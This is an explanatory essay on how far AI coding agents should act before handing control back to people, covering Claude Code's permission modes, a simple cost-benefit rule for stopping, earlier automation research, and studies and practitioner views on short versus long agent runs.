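# How far AI agents should act before returning control to people

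## What leash length is and what it trades off

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking buttons on a web page. A person gives the agent a goal, and it works towards that goal over many steps until it stops and the person reviews the work, answers a question or decides what happens next. Leash length is how much the agent does between one stop and the next.

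A short leash lets a person catch errors early, but it takes up their time, and an agent that needs constant supervision saves little work. A long leash frees the person, but an early mistake can spread into everything the agent builds on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes the two extremes for agents that operate ordinary software. Confirming every step can take as long as doing the job by hand, or longer, while confirming only at the end can force a complete restart because of one error. Most of the argument over leash length is about where a given task belongs between these extremes, and who or what should decide.

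### One task, step by step

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way. It consists of a language model and what Anthropic calls a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and controls what it may run. The model reads the person's request and chooses a step. The harness runs that step with a tool, such as a file search, and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the task is complete. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides it into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though these phases blend together.

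Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of asking for a like button. With some invented detail, the task might go as follows. The agent searches a website's code for the page that displays posts, opens that file, and opens another that describes the database. It edits the page to add the button, writes a file of instructions for changing the database to store likes, and runs them. Then it runs the project's tests. One fails, so the agent edits the page again and reruns the tests, which pass. It reports that the button works. That makes nine steps in a single turn, which is everything an agent does from a user's message until it stops.

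Control could have returned to the person in six ways. With plan approval, the agent would have described its plan and waited for an answer before making the first edit. Mistakes are easy to correct at that stage, such as a plan to store only the number of likes when the site's owner wants to know who liked what. A permission prompt comes later, when the harness shows the person a single action, such as the command that changes the database, and runs it only if the person allows it. The agent could also have chosen to ask a question, such as whether visitors without an account can like a post, but this depends on the model recognising that it doesn't know the answer.

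A scheduled check-in doesn't depend on that. The agent stops at a point chosen beforehand, such as after every five steps or once the database work is finished, and the person reviews the work so far. The person can also interrupt the agent at any time, but this only helps if they are watching when something goes wrong, such as when the agent opens the wrong file. The end review comes last. After the agent reports that it has finished, the person tries the button, reads the changed code, and accepts the work or sends it back.

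### Steps, minutes and permitted actions

People measure the leash in steps, in minutes, and by the kinds of action the agent may take alone. The metrics that software engineer Addy Osmani recommends to teams in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) include one for each: the mean number of agent actions per human instruction, the mean time between interventions, and the percentage of actions that are auto-approved, meaning they go through without a permission prompt.

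Leash length can be measured in steps, time or permitted actions, and the three measures can give very different results. Zhou and colleagues put long computer tasks at around 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, or 20 seconds to a minute per step. But running a test suite for twenty minutes is one step, and an agent could open a couple of hundred files in the same time. A leash defined by permitted actions has no fixed length in steps or time. An agent that may do anything except publish code might stop after ten seconds or work through the night, depending on when it needs to publish.

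Which unit matters depends on what can go wrong. Steps or minutes are a fair guide when the danger is wasted work, since redoing an hour's work takes about an hour. They are nearly useless when the agent might delete the only copy of a database, because the deletion takes one step and perhaps a second. Only a limit on the kinds of action the agent can take would stop that.

### The settings of one agent

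Claude Code's controls are mostly of this last sort. In early December 2026, Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* listed six modes, which differ in what the agent can do without a permission prompt.

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the working folders, and a few other actions that need no approval | Sensitive work, unfamiliar code |
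| acceptEdits | Reading, editing files, and common file commands such as moving and copying | Code that the person is reviewing along the way |
| plan | Reading, plus commands that an automatic reviewer approves, where one is available | Exploring code before changing it |
| auto | Everything, with background safety checks | Long tasks, fewer prompts |
| dontAsk | Reading files in the working folders, and tools that someone approved in advance; the harness refuses nearly everything else | Scripts and automated pipelines |
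| bypassPermissions | Everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

The like button job would run very differently under each of these settings. Of its nine steps, three edit files and three run commands, so Manual mode could produce six permission prompts. In acceptEdits mode the agent edits files without asking, which leaves at most three prompts. In plan mode it can't edit anything until the person approves a plan. In auto mode there may be no prompts, because a second model automatically allows or blocks actions in the person's place. In dontAsk mode the job would fail at the first edit unless someone had approved editing beforehand.

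Most people now start in auto mode, which has been Claude Code's default since version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Enterprise customers still started in Manual in September 2026. The leash can also shorten during a run. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude Code returns to manual approvals if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

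Even in its most permissive mode, Claude Code passes the agent's own questions to the user and asks before using any tool the user has marked as requiring a prompt. It also asks before running commands that would delete critical folders, although the user can turn off that protection in bypassPermissions mode. Users are warned to use that mode only in isolated machines, which provide a different kind of safeguard. Permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action, while a sandbox, an isolated environment, limits which files and networks the action can reach. None of the six modes pauses the agent after a set number of steps or minutes, so a person who wants a check-in every 15 minutes has to arrange it some other way.

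### What one stop is worth

Whether a given stop is worth making comes down to a short calculation. Four quantities enter it:

- *e* is the chance that the next stretch of work is wrong. The stretch may be one command or everything that follows from a plan.
- *h* is the catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer stops when shown them.
- *L* is the loss that the person avoids by catching the error now and not later.
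- *q* is the cost of stopping.

An error is there to find with probability *e*, and the reviewer finds it with probability *h*, so the stop saves *e* × *h* × *L* on average. It costs *q* whether or not anything is wrong. The stop therefore pays when

*e* × *h* × *L* > *q*.

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of going wrong, the reviewer catches every error, an error would take ten minutes to fix later, and a stop takes one minute. The expected saving from stopping is 0.05 × 1 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, which is less than the minute the stop takes, so the agent should carry on. Now suppose the next command changes the database, and the same error would take 100 minutes to fix because someone would have to restore the database from a backup. The expected saving rises to 5 minutes, so the agent should stop.

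That second answer assumes a perfect reviewer. With *h* = 0.136, a catch rate that researchers have measured, the saving falls to 0.05 × 0.136 × 100 = 0.68 minutes, and the stop is no longer worthwhile, even though the agent and the danger are the same. With the other numbers held fixed, the reviewer would have to catch more than 20% of errors to make the stop worthwhile. At a 13.6% catch rate, the loss at stake would have to exceed about 147 minutes.

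The symbols *L* and *q* are easy to misread. *L* is only the damage that this particular stop prevents. That is the whole loss if the action is irreversible, but only the extra work that accumulates before the end review if that review would find the mistake anyway. *q* includes the agent's wait for a reply as well as the user's reading. Clicking "allow" takes a second, but an agent that asks just after its user has left for a meeting may wait an hour.

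The rule also has no term for a reviewer who refuses an acceptable action, and it assumes each stop leaves the person just as attentive for the next one. Still, it shows where people disagree. People who want frequent approval usually believe that *e* or *L* is large, while those who want long runs tend to think that *h* is small or *q* is large. Later sections cover the dispute over all four values.

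### Earlier versions of the problem

Long before language models, engineers were asking how much a machine should do alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. At the highest, the computer acts on its own and decides whether to tell the person anything. Users of coding agents will recognize some of the levels in between. In one, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. In another, it acts unless the person stops it in time, and in a third, it acts and then reports.

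Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents the scale as an answer to the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to use, but Sheridan and Verplank had intended it only as a description.

A method for choosing came in 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that worked alongside an email program. LookOut read each message that the user opened and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and try to fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option two utilities between 0 and 1, one for the case where the user wanted the service and one for the case where the user did not. The expected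 utility of acting, for example, is

*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted),

and the system takes whichever option scores highest.

In a made-up example, acting is worth 1 if the user wanted the action and 0 if not, asking is worth 0.9 if they wanted it and 0.6 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.4 and 0.8. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 0.29, asking is best between there and about 0.86, and acting is best above that. LookOut let users set the utilities themselves or set the two thresholds directly.

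The upper threshold is the same as the one-stop rule. In the example, asking before a wanted action loses 0.1, so *q* = 0.1. Asking before an unwanted action gains 0.6 after subtracting that 0.1, so *L* = 0.7. With *h* = 1, stopping is worthwhile when *e* × 0.7 > 0.1, which means the chance of being wrong is above roughly 14%, or *p* is below roughly 86%. Horvitz has no separate symbol for a user who gives the wrong answer, so a designer who expected careless answers would have to lower the utility of asking manually.

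Horvitz also saw that the timing of an interruption affects how disruptive it is. LookOut's users needed more time with long messages before they were ready for help with scheduling, so the system waited longer before offering it. The method settles one decision at a time, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it does not cover long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones.

A robot's performance declines the longer it goes without a person's attention. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Neglect time is shorter in more difficult surroundings. For example, a robot that drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle has a longer neglect time in an open field than among closely spaced trees.

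Olsen and Goodrich calculate the fraction of a person's time that one robot demands as *IE* / (*IE* + *NT*), where *NT* is neglect time and *IE* is the effort of each interaction, roughly the time it takes. If a robot does nine minutes of useful work after one minute of instruction, it takes up a tenth of the person's time, and in theory one person could run ten of them. In practice the number is lower, because each robot takes more effort when the person has more of them to keep in mind.

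They also noticed that a measure in minutes can mislead. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time goes up even though it gets no more done. Likewise, a slow coding agent can run unattended for many minutes without doing more work. Neglect time depends on the machine and its task, whereas people set the leash length. When the leash is longer than the neglect time, the person comes back to an agent that has already stopped being useful.

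### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that the leash need not lengthen as agents improve. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, which developers can choose separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

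The paper illustrates this by giving one agent the same request at five levels, to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and computer stay the same, and only the user's role changes. An *operator* plans and leads the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* comments on the plan and gives direction while the agent does the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

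The argument that autonomy is separate from capability is sound as far as it goes, since a developer can make any agent stop and ask. It is less clear that the two are so separate in practice, and the paper's proposal for measuring autonomy blurs the distinction. An evaluator would run an agent on a set of tasks with a helper standing by, increase the help until the agent reaches a target score, and assign the autonomy level according to how much help it needed. This would partly measure capability, because an agent that needs little help is more or less a capable one.

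*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates an agent's capability and its allowed autonomy on separate scales. It connects the two by setting, for each level of capability, the highest autonomy that an organisation should allow. The organisation may choose a lower level.

In the one-stop rule, a more capable agent mainly has a smaller *e*. The other three quantities depend much more on the reviewer and the job. Osmani similarly advises engineers that a payment system rewrite with strong tests, reviewer agents and a clean way to undo the changes can support a much longer leash than an automated documentation job with no reliable reference for checking the text.

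## The case for short steps and frequent approval

The best-known case for short steps comes from *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder and former head of AI at Tesla, gave to students in June 2025. He described programming with a model as a loop in which the model writes code and the person verifies it, and he wanted that loop to run as fast as possible. A model can produce a thousand lines almost instantly, but the person still has to check that they do the right thing, without bugs or security holes. "It's not useful to me to get a diff of 1,000 lines," he said, using the programmers' term for a list of the lines that a change adds and removes.

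Karpathy saw two ways to speed up the loop. One was to make checking quicker with better displays, such as a red and green diff that the user accepts or rejects with a keystroke. The other was to "keep the AI on the leash", which in his own work meant asking for one small, concrete thing at a time. He also advised spending longer writing each request, because vague requests tend to produce work that fails the check, and the person then has to ask again.

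He also wanted products to have an "autonomy slider." In the code editor Cursor, the user can let the model complete a line, rewrite a selected passage, change a whole file, or work freely across the project. This slider sets how much code one request can change, which Claude Code's permission modes do not.

Karpathy expected people to move the autonomy slider slowly. In 2013 he rode through Palo Alto in a self-driving car for about 30 minutes without a single intervention and thought the technology was imminent, but twelve years later engineers were still working on it. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records the lesson he drew, that a product has to work every time, while a demo has to work only once. He reserved this caution for serious work. On weekend projects he was happy to accept code without reading it, which he had named "vibe coding", and by March 2026 he had an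 agent in charge of his house (Fortune, 2026).

Other developers still argued for close steering in 2026. They based this on three claims, and a person could accept any one without the others.

### Small changes are easier to check

In SE Radio's *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), Gorman, who trains software teams, argues that writing code was never the slow part of making software. Agents produce large batches of changes, which then wait to be reviewed, tested and merged. He compares a coding agent to a fire hose and advises running it "in these very short bursts", each producing no more than the team can handle.

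Gorman himself has the model work in very short steps. To build an online shopping cart, he first asks it for a test that checks whether a customer can add one item. He runs the test and watches it fail, since the feature doesn't exist yet. Then he clears the model's context, the text it is working from, and asks for the simplest code that will pass the test. He settled on this method after letting agents do more on their own. He gave up on running several agents at once within a week, went back to one agent that retried a task in a loop, and finally took control of the process himself.

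In the one-stop rule, this claim means that the catch rate *h* falls as the diff grows. As an invented example, suppose a 1,000-line job has ten equal parts, each with a 5% chance of containing an error. One review at the end catches 40% of errors, while ten reviews of 100 lines each catch 80%. Reading takes the same time either way, but the reviewer needs two minutes to get back into the task at each extra stop. The nine extra stops take 18 minutes and catch 0.2 more errors on average, so they save time overall if a missed error would waste more than 90 minutes. If smaller diffs raised the catch rate only to 50%, a missed error would have to waste more than six hours for the extra stops to save time.

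The size of the effect matters a great deal, but the advocates mostly argue from experience. Gorman cites data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams, as showing that delays and production failures are rising. The data fit his argument, but they describe whole teams and can't isolate the effect of a diff's size.

### Early corrections stop a mistake from spreading

Once a model takes a wrong turn, Gorman told SE Radio, "you're now building on top of that." In the like button example, a person who sees the decision to store only the number of likes straight away can correct it in one sentence. By the end of the task, the page, the database and the tests all depend on that decision.

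Some design mistakes also stay hidden for a long time. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach retells a case in which an agent matched users' accounts by email address, which worked until one user had two different addresses. A review at the end might well have missed the problem, because the program ran correctly on every case anyone had tried. Someone asked to approve the design when the agent chose it would have been more likely to ask what happens when the addresses differ, though they might not have thought of it either.

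Gorman takes this argument much further than he needs to. He calls it a fantasy that someone could specify 20 features, go to the pub and come back to working software, and says he has seen nobody succeed. However, *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 102 Reddit threads from the summer of 2026, and one developer there described agents running "for days without interruption" and producing clean, efficient code. A Reddit comment isn't strong evidence, but it is enough to show that Gorman shouldn't call the idea a fantasy.

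Gorman makes a more careful version of this argument in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026). Checks that are good enough to support a longer run cost money, and at some point they cost more than the longer run saves. Gorman suspects that the best run length still involves a person in the loop. That may be right, but it depends on prices, and the answer will change as models and automated tests improve.

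Frequent correction can also introduce errors. Another developer in the threads complained of "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent builds on its own earlier assumptions with each fix. Gorman clears the context between tasks partly to guard against this. Someone who stops the agent often but keeps everything in one long conversation lacks that protection.

### A person who follows each change still understands the code

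Short steps also help people understand the code, which would matter even if the agent never made a mistake. Somebody will eventually have to repair or extend the code, and that is easier for a person who watched it take shape. Karpathy gave this reason for his own habits in a March 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that he rarely went all the way with vibe coding and usually looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

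Edward Yang writes in *Read Less, Steer More* that the junior engineers he was coaching found that agents left them with far too much code to read, and asked how to get better at reading it. He told them instead to steer more by treating the agent as a very fast typist, making it justify anything that looked odd, and insisting on having things their own way. "No one complains about having to read code they just wrote," he points out, and this is also true, to a lesser degree, of code that a person has directed closely.

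Chirag, in *Take Smaller Steps Than You Think You Need To*, adds that people confuse code that is easy to generate with code that is easy to change. An agent can regenerate a large block in minutes, but if nobody reasoned through the block in the first place, finding a bad assumption in it takes as long as it ever did.

The one-stop rule leaves this benefit out, since it only counts errors. If *u* is the time that a better understanding saves later, a stop pays when

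*e* × *h* × *L* + *u* > *q*.

If the agent is flawless, *e* is zero, but stopping is still worthwhile when *u* is larger than *q*. For a throwaway program, *u* is close to zero, which is why Karpathy could recommend both a tight leash and vibe coding without contradicting himself.

But *u* is very hard to measure. Gorman says CircleCI's data show teams taking longer to fix problems in production over the past two or three years, and he suspects that nobody understands the code any more. He could be right, but agents have also increased the amount of code that could contain a fault, and that alone might slow repairs. Stopping also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person who clicks "allow" without reading learns nothing.

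### Increments against whole-task delegation

Microsoft researchers came closest to testing this view in *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025). They watched 19 of the company's developers use Cursor's agent on 33 unresolved bugs and feature requests. The developers knew the code because they had already contributed to the projects. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a very old model by late 2026.

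Some developers asked the agent to solve the whole issue at once. Others split the issue into sub-tasks and started each one only when they were satisfied with the one before. Kumar and colleagues counted an issue as a success if the developer was happy enough with the code to submit it, even if the session was too short for some setup or testing. They excluded four issues that developers dropped for unrelated reasons. Of the remaining 29, 16 succeeded.

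| What the developer did | Success rate if they did | Success rate if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in increments (the others handed over the whole issue) | 83% | 38% |
| Gave the agent expert knowledge of the code | 64% (14 of 22) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 79% (11 of 14) | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 53% (10 of 19) | 60% (6 of 10) |

Working in increments took more effort, averaging 11.0 prompts per issue against 7.0. The developers grew nervous when the agent did a lot at once. They cut it off early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, but in only 9% of the others. One developer had to abandon an issue because a long series of terminal commands had corrupted the project's environment, which an earlier stop might have prevented.

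The gap between 83% and 38% is large, but it comes from very few issues. The percentages are consistent with about 10 successes in 12 for the incremental approach and 6 in 16 for the whole-issue approach. With those counts, two fewer incremental successes and two more whole-issue successes would have made the rates 67% and 50%. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests and warn that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

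### Whether working in increments causes success

The developers in *Sharp Tools* chose their own strategies, so the issues they worked through in increments may have differed from those they handed over whole. One participant handed over self-contained issues whole and guided the agent more closely on issues that touched several parts of the code. If the others did the same, the incremental group had the harder issues, and the real advantage of increments is larger than it appears. Another participant began by handing over the whole issue and stepped in once the agent started making errors, which makes the two groups harder to separate.

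A more serious problem is that developers who worked in increments also told the agent more. They included expert knowledge in 64% of their prompts for code changes, compared with 47% for the whole-issue group, and they more often read the existing code themselves. Perhaps the agent did better because it had that knowledge, and the stops helped only by giving developers a chance to share it. If so, a detailed plan at the start might work as well as ten check-ins. But Kumar and colleagues also point out that developers find it hard to foresee what an agent will need to know. In their sessions, much of the expert knowledge came out only as feedback on a first attempt, which is a good reason to have at least one early check-in.

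Prompt counts are even harder to interpret. Successful issues took 10.3 prompts on average and unsuccessful ones 7.1, but developers who give up early also stop prompting. The count also depends on the developer's standards, as Gorman argues in *How Many Tries We Need Using Coding Agents* (2026). Stanley Kubrick shot many takes and Ed Wood rarely shot more than one, but that doesn't make Wood the better director. Each developer in *Sharp Tools* judged their own success, so an undemanding one could report success after a few prompts with code that a stricter colleague would have rejected.

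Run length can also be misleading when task difficulty is ignored. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents working alone, the link between run length and failure changed direction depending on whether the researchers controlled for task difficulty or for which agent did the task. A long run may fail because the task was hard, not because the run was long. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign strategies to developers working on comparable issues.

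### What professionals do

Later studies give more evidence about how developers work than about the results. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers on tasks of their own choosing and surveyed another 99 (*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, 2025). The observed developers had the agent carry out a median of 1.8 plan steps per prompt. A plan step is an instruction, such as an item on a to-do list, and may take the agent many actions. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

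Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change, and all nine were working in areas they knew well. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas and didn't always read the code, but instead watched the agent's decisions and tried out the program. In the survey, nobody described agents as suitable for completely autonomous work, even though the respondents were probably enthusiasts, since Huang and colleagues had recruited them through AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

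Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that the developers began supervising an agent before it started work, by configuring it and planning the work with it. They then monitored the agent as it ran and reviewed the result. They settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

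The evidence from newer models is more mixed. Park and colleagues read Reddit posts and observed 19 experienced developers working with agents such as Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Small units of work were still popular. One Reddit user broke features down further than when coding by hand and reported "a lot more success". But many developers no longer watched the agent while it worked, and one participant said he watched YouTube instead. Park and colleagues therefore added a stage called Wait to their description of supervision, for the time when the agent runs and the person does something else.

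The Reddit sample probably overstates how closely people supervise, since the researchers picked the threads with the most passages about supervision. Even in those threads, developers said they put their effort into a good plan so they could leave the agent alone afterwards. A year earlier, by contrast, Huang and colleagues saw developers with 70-step plans still release only a few steps at a time. Neither team compared success rates, so the gap in *Sharp Tools* might have grown, shrunk or disappeared with the models of 2026.

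### Why not write the code yourself?

The obvious objection is that a person who has to check everything might as well do the work. Tan (2026) makes this objection as a joke in *How Manual Coding Changed the Way I Work*, which parodies a gushing advertisement for agentic coding by replacing "agentic" with "manual". A feature now takes Tan a few hours instead of the few minutes the agent took, but Tan claims to get more done "because I spend less time checking code I didn't write".

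Huang and colleagues describe a randomised trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They were 19% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote. The trial shows that careful developers can lose time overall without noticing, but it can't show that the reading caused the slowdown, and the tools have improved a lot since.

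Defenders of short steps reply that people should approve coherent changes that make sense by themselves and that a person can test, rather than keystrokes or single commands. In *My LLM coding workflow going into 2026*, Osmani asks for one function, bug fix or feature at a time and tests it before asking for the next. Yang wants beginners to read every edit as it comes, but only to train their intuition. With modern agents, he thinks it is better to let edits through without an approval prompt.

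In the like button task, some of the six possible prompts in Manual mode would show a single command with little sign of its purpose. Someone who instead approved coherent changes might stop twice, once when the database can store likes and once when the button works and its tests pass. They also wouldn't have to read all of a change to check it. Willison (2026) argues that there have always been better ways to check a change than reading all of its code. A good test can confirm in seconds what might take ten minutes to establish by reading, although it doesn't help the person understand the code.

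This is a good answer to the objection, but it is also a large concession, because a coherent change has no fixed size and can grow as agents improve. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026), an engineering lead, says he no longer writes code by hand and rarely opens a code file. He usually first sees the code in a pull request, a bundle of changes that a developer or agent submits for review, and he still reads the diff. If the diff is small enough to check properly, Karpathy might well call that a short leash, even though the agent could have taken a great many steps or worked for a long time before the review.

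## The case for long runs and review at the end

By March 2026 Karpathy had dropped much of his earlier advice. In the No Priors podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he said he had probably not typed a line of code since December, when the models became good enough for him to delegate nearly all his coding to them. To get the most out of agents, he argued, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck", which means arranging the work so that nobody has to be there to write the next prompt.

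Karpathy's example was AutoResearch, a project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. He gave the agent an objective, a metric and limits on what it could change, then left it running overnight. He had already tuned the training by hand, drawing on two decades of experience, but the agent still found better settings he had missed. The metric was essential because the agent could use it to check whether each change had helped, without a person reviewing the results. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* therefore limits his advice to areas where an objective metric exists.

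### One person, many agents

A person's working day has a fixed number of hours, while starting another agent only costs money. Olsen and Goodrich's formula from robotics shows roughly how much the spacing of stops matters. An agent that works for two minutes and then needs 30 seconds of answers takes up a fifth of a person's time, so one person could run at most five. An agent that works for an hour and then needs a five-minute review takes up a thirteenth, so one person could run up to 13, even though each stop is ten times as long.

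These are upper limits, and people who get close to them have little time for review. Karpathy told the No Priors podcast about the developer Peter Steinberger, who keeps around ten code repositories open and moves between the agents working in them. Each agent takes about 20 minutes per task. With ten running, one finishes every two minutes on average, which is all the time Steinberger would have to check its work and give it a new task. Karpathy said he himself reviewed code as well as possible, depending on how much he cared about it.

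In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani argues that the right number of agents is however many a person can review properly. He puts this in the low single digits for most people, even though the software will start 20. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions open, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

Zhou also runs agents overnight, including one that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. If it had needed permission for a command at 10:05, it would have waited for the rest of the night. His team uses these runs to improve the scores of its self-driving software. An agent studies cases that the software missed, proposes a change, runs experiments and tries again. Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe has agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than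 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests.

Anthropic sells the agent in these stories and chose which customers to feature, so the stories are evidence that overnight runs can work but offer little evidence of how often they do. The same customers also still check the agent's actions during some kinds of work. Zhou goes back to approving actions when the agent reviews a colleague's code, because its comments go out in his name. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent can change live infrastructure.

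### How long people let agents run

The best public figures on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed for months, but other measures had changed a lot.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th-percentile turn, October 2025 to January 2026 | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
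| Sessions on full auto-approve, new users against those with 750 sessions | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted, new users against experienced ones | 5% | About 9% |
| Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff, August to December 2025 | 5.4 | 3.3 |

Only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, so the first row describes the most ambitious uses rather than typical use.

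Experienced users both approve more and interrupt more, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise. New users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which fits that account. In another 17%, they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

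More mundane explanations are also possible. A turn without permission prompts contains more uninterrupted work and so more chances to interrupt, which means a higher rate of interruptions per turn needn't show that users are watching more closely. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The study covered people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

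Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew smoothly rather than jumping in length with each new release, as they should have if the models' abilities were the limit. Another is that Anthropic's staff intervened less while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also cites METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes.

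The comparison with METR is the weakest of these, as Anthropic more or less admits. METR's five hours is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent worked. An agent that finishes a five-hour job in 20 minutes would look underused even though it had used all the autonomy it was given. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent alone when failure has serious consequences. The staff figures are better evidence, though a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, and the models improved during those months. The figures suggest that staff were right to intervene less than they had in August, but they don't show how much less they could safely have intervened.

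Turn length is a poor measure of autonomy because it depends on speed, as it did with Olsen and Goodrich's robots. Anthropic had just released a mode for Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast, which would shorten turns. Splitting a job among several helpers working at once would also shorten them. Turn length also depends on the mix of users and tasks. After mid-January, the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks, and people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter over that period, although the agents hadn't become less capable.

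Later figures are higher but even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that by the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In August, Vorwerck reported that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. But a setting that removes most prompts will lengthen the gaps between them regardless of how good the work is. And now that auto mode is the default, running without prompts is no longer much evidence that a person has decided to trust the agent.

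### What a stop costs the person

The time a stop takes, *q*, might be five seconds for someone who is watching the agent and two minutes for someone who has to leave other work to answer it. That difference can determine whether stopping is worthwhile. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous and the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the rate used earlier. A five-second stop then saves time on average if a mistake would waste more than about an hour. For a two-minute stop, the mistake would have to waste more than 24 hours.

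Waiting for the agent is a burden even for someone who stays at the screen. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) summarises older research in which delays made people less satisfied and unexpected delays frustrated them. One standard guideline sets ten seconds as the limit for keeping a waiting person's attention. In *The Prompt-Wait-Evaluate Loop*, Dargo (2026) contrasts prompting a coding agent with typing code, where programmers know what the next line should do and quickly see whether it works. Someone prompting an agent may wait for minutes, then read whatever comes back and prompt again. Dargo calls this the opposite of flow, the state of being completely absorbed in a task.

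Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argues that medium-length waits are the worst. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025), its announcement of two fast search models, estimates that the probability of breaking a user's flow grows by 10% with every second of waiting. Compounded, that makes it 1.6 times its starting value after five seconds and 6.7 times after twenty. Cognition aims for responses within five seconds to avoid what it calls the "Semi-Async Valley of Death". Graphcoder's *Bridging the semi-async valley of death* explains the name. A wait of a few seconds keeps the developer in flow, and a wait of many minutes frees them to do something else, but during a wait in between they sit and watch a spinner.

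*Thinking Fast and Slow* (Bhakta, 2026) puts the worst length for an agent's turn at around one minute, with both shorter and longer turns being better. If that is right, the typical Claude Code turn, at 45 seconds, is very close to the worst length.

All three companies sell software for coding agents, and none of these sources includes measurements to support its curve. Pan and colleagues call their estimate rough and their five-second limit arbitrary. The idea is plausible and matches developers' complaints, but it isn't an established finding. It also supports two opposite remedies, either letting the agent run for an hour or making it so fast that frequent check-ins stop being annoying. Cognition took the second approach with a model that cut the time for a simple configuration edit from around 20 seconds to under five.

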